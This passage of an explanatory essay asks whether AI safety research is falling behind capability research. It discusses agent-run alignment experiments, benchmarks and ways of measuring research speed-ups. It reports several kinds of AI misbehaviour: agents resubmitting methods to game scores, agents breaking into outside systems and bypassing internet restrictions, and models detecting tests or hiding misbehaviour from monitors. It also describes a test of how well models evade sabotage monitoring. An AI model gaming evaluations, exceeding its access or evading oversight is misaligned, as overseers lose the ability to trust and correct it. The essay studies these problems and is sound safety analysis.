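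Chen and colleagues measured the share of the remaining possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five benchmarks, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that achieved 64% on one and 4% on the other would score √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%, whereas an ordinary average would give 34%. The agents therefore had to make progress on every benchmark to score well. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

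This design largely avoids safetywashing, because half an hour of training is unlikely to make a small model much more capable in general. The best methods reduced all ten failures, did better than the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, which took them 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of that many noisy scores is partly luck.

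In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training and the audit covered only ten failures, so 60 hours of automated work does not replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

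Monitoring software flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure may not be a good predictor of how a system that tried harder would behave.

The larger doubt is about failures that nobody has a test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A company would then wrongly believe that its next model was aligned. Chen and colleagues add that some serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment much slower, so they warn that alignment may improve more slowly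 than capability.

Safety research could fall behind capability research even if AI speeds up both. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI does tasks with a clear score ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, and that such tasks take up 80% of the time in capability research but only 50% in safety research. Capability research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of the time it used to, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Safety research takes 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% of the time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. To keep the old balance, a company would have to roughly double its safety staff relative to its capability staff.

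### What the incidents of 2026 can show

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their agents broke into outside systems or bypassed internet restrictions. OpenAI also reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is more direct evidence that safety is lagging behind capability than a single break-in is, because it compares models on the same safety property.

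An incident shows that a safeguard failed under particular conditions, but not how much safety research the company had done or whether more research would have prevented the failure. Engineers have long known how to cut off internet traffic, as Anthropic did after its incidents, so the failure was partly in not using existing knowledge. But cutting off traffic doesn't explain why agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, which is a question for alignment research.

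As with robot accidents, the number of known incidents is a poor guide to the trend in misbehaviour. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in one year, misbehave in 5 of them, and get caught once. The next year they carry out 10 million tasks, misbehave in 20, and get caught 16 times because monitoring has improved. Known incidents have risen 16-fold, although misbehaviour per task has fallen by 60%. Conversely, a low number of known incidents may mean that agents are safer or that they hide misbehaviour better. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record every attempt by an AI system to undermine their research, but warn that the count could be far too low if the systems try to avoid detection.

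### Why there is no common scale

Whether safety improves more slowly than capability can depend on how the gains are calculated, even when each calculation is correct. Suppose a new model completes 60% of a set of difficult tasks, up from 40%, and refuses 99% of dangerous requests, up from 98%. In percentage points, capability has improved 20 times as much as safety. But the share of dangerous requests the model answers has halved, while the share of tasks it fails has fallen by only a third, so by that measure safety has improved more. If people also make five times as many dangerous requests as before, the number of dangerous answers will be 2.5 times what it was.

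Safety scores are also only loosely connected to harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates and 81% cover only known risks that their designers defined in advance. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of those for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common. By their formula, about one request in 90,000 would lead to a harmful answer about self-harm, and about one in 110 to unwanted sexual content. The figure they print for sexual content is lower and doesn't follow from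 the formula. Unwanted sexual content would therefore be about 800 times as common as harmful answers about self-harm, even though the two refusal rates are fairly similar. The formula doesn't account for severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal person could matter more than many explicit stories.

Safety is also harder to demonstrate than capability, partly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A rising safety score could therefore mean that models have become better at detecting tests. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

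### Comparing the speed of research

Safety and capability results have no common scale. One way to deal with this is to compare how much AI speeds up each kind of research, since a speed-up means the same thing in both. Chan and colleagues describe 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and recommend that companies use three of them to compare safety with capability.

| Metric | What a company would compare | Main weakness |
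|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Its scores on safety research and on capability research | Most existing tests cover software engineering |
| Controlled experiments | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams, on both kinds of task | Expensive, and results depend on the people and tasks |
| Staff surveys | Time that safety teams and other teams say AI saves them | People misjudge how much AI helps them |

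Surveys would be easiest to start with, because most companies already have the means to run them. If safety researchers said AI had made them 20% faster and the people training new models said 100%, managers would have an early sign that AI was speeding up capability work more than safety work, even if both groups exaggerated. Tests would be more objective, but someone would first have to write more of them for work such as interpretability and red-teaming. Tests would also favour tasks with clear answers, so they could miss the vague problems where safety research is most likely to fall behind.

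A safety team could run experiments twice as fast and still learn little from them. Another of Chan and colleagues' proposals comes closer to measuring results by comparing a capability with a safeguard. A company would tell an AI system to sabotage research in a closed copy of its work environment and record how often its monitoring detected the attempts. If it repeated the test with each new model and the detection rate fell from 95% to 80%, the models' ability to evade that monitoring would have grown faster than the monitoring had improved. The test wouldn't show whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to, and a closed copy is never quite realistic. But it would measure one ability and one safeguard on the same scale, as top speed and safe stopping speed are for a delivery robot.
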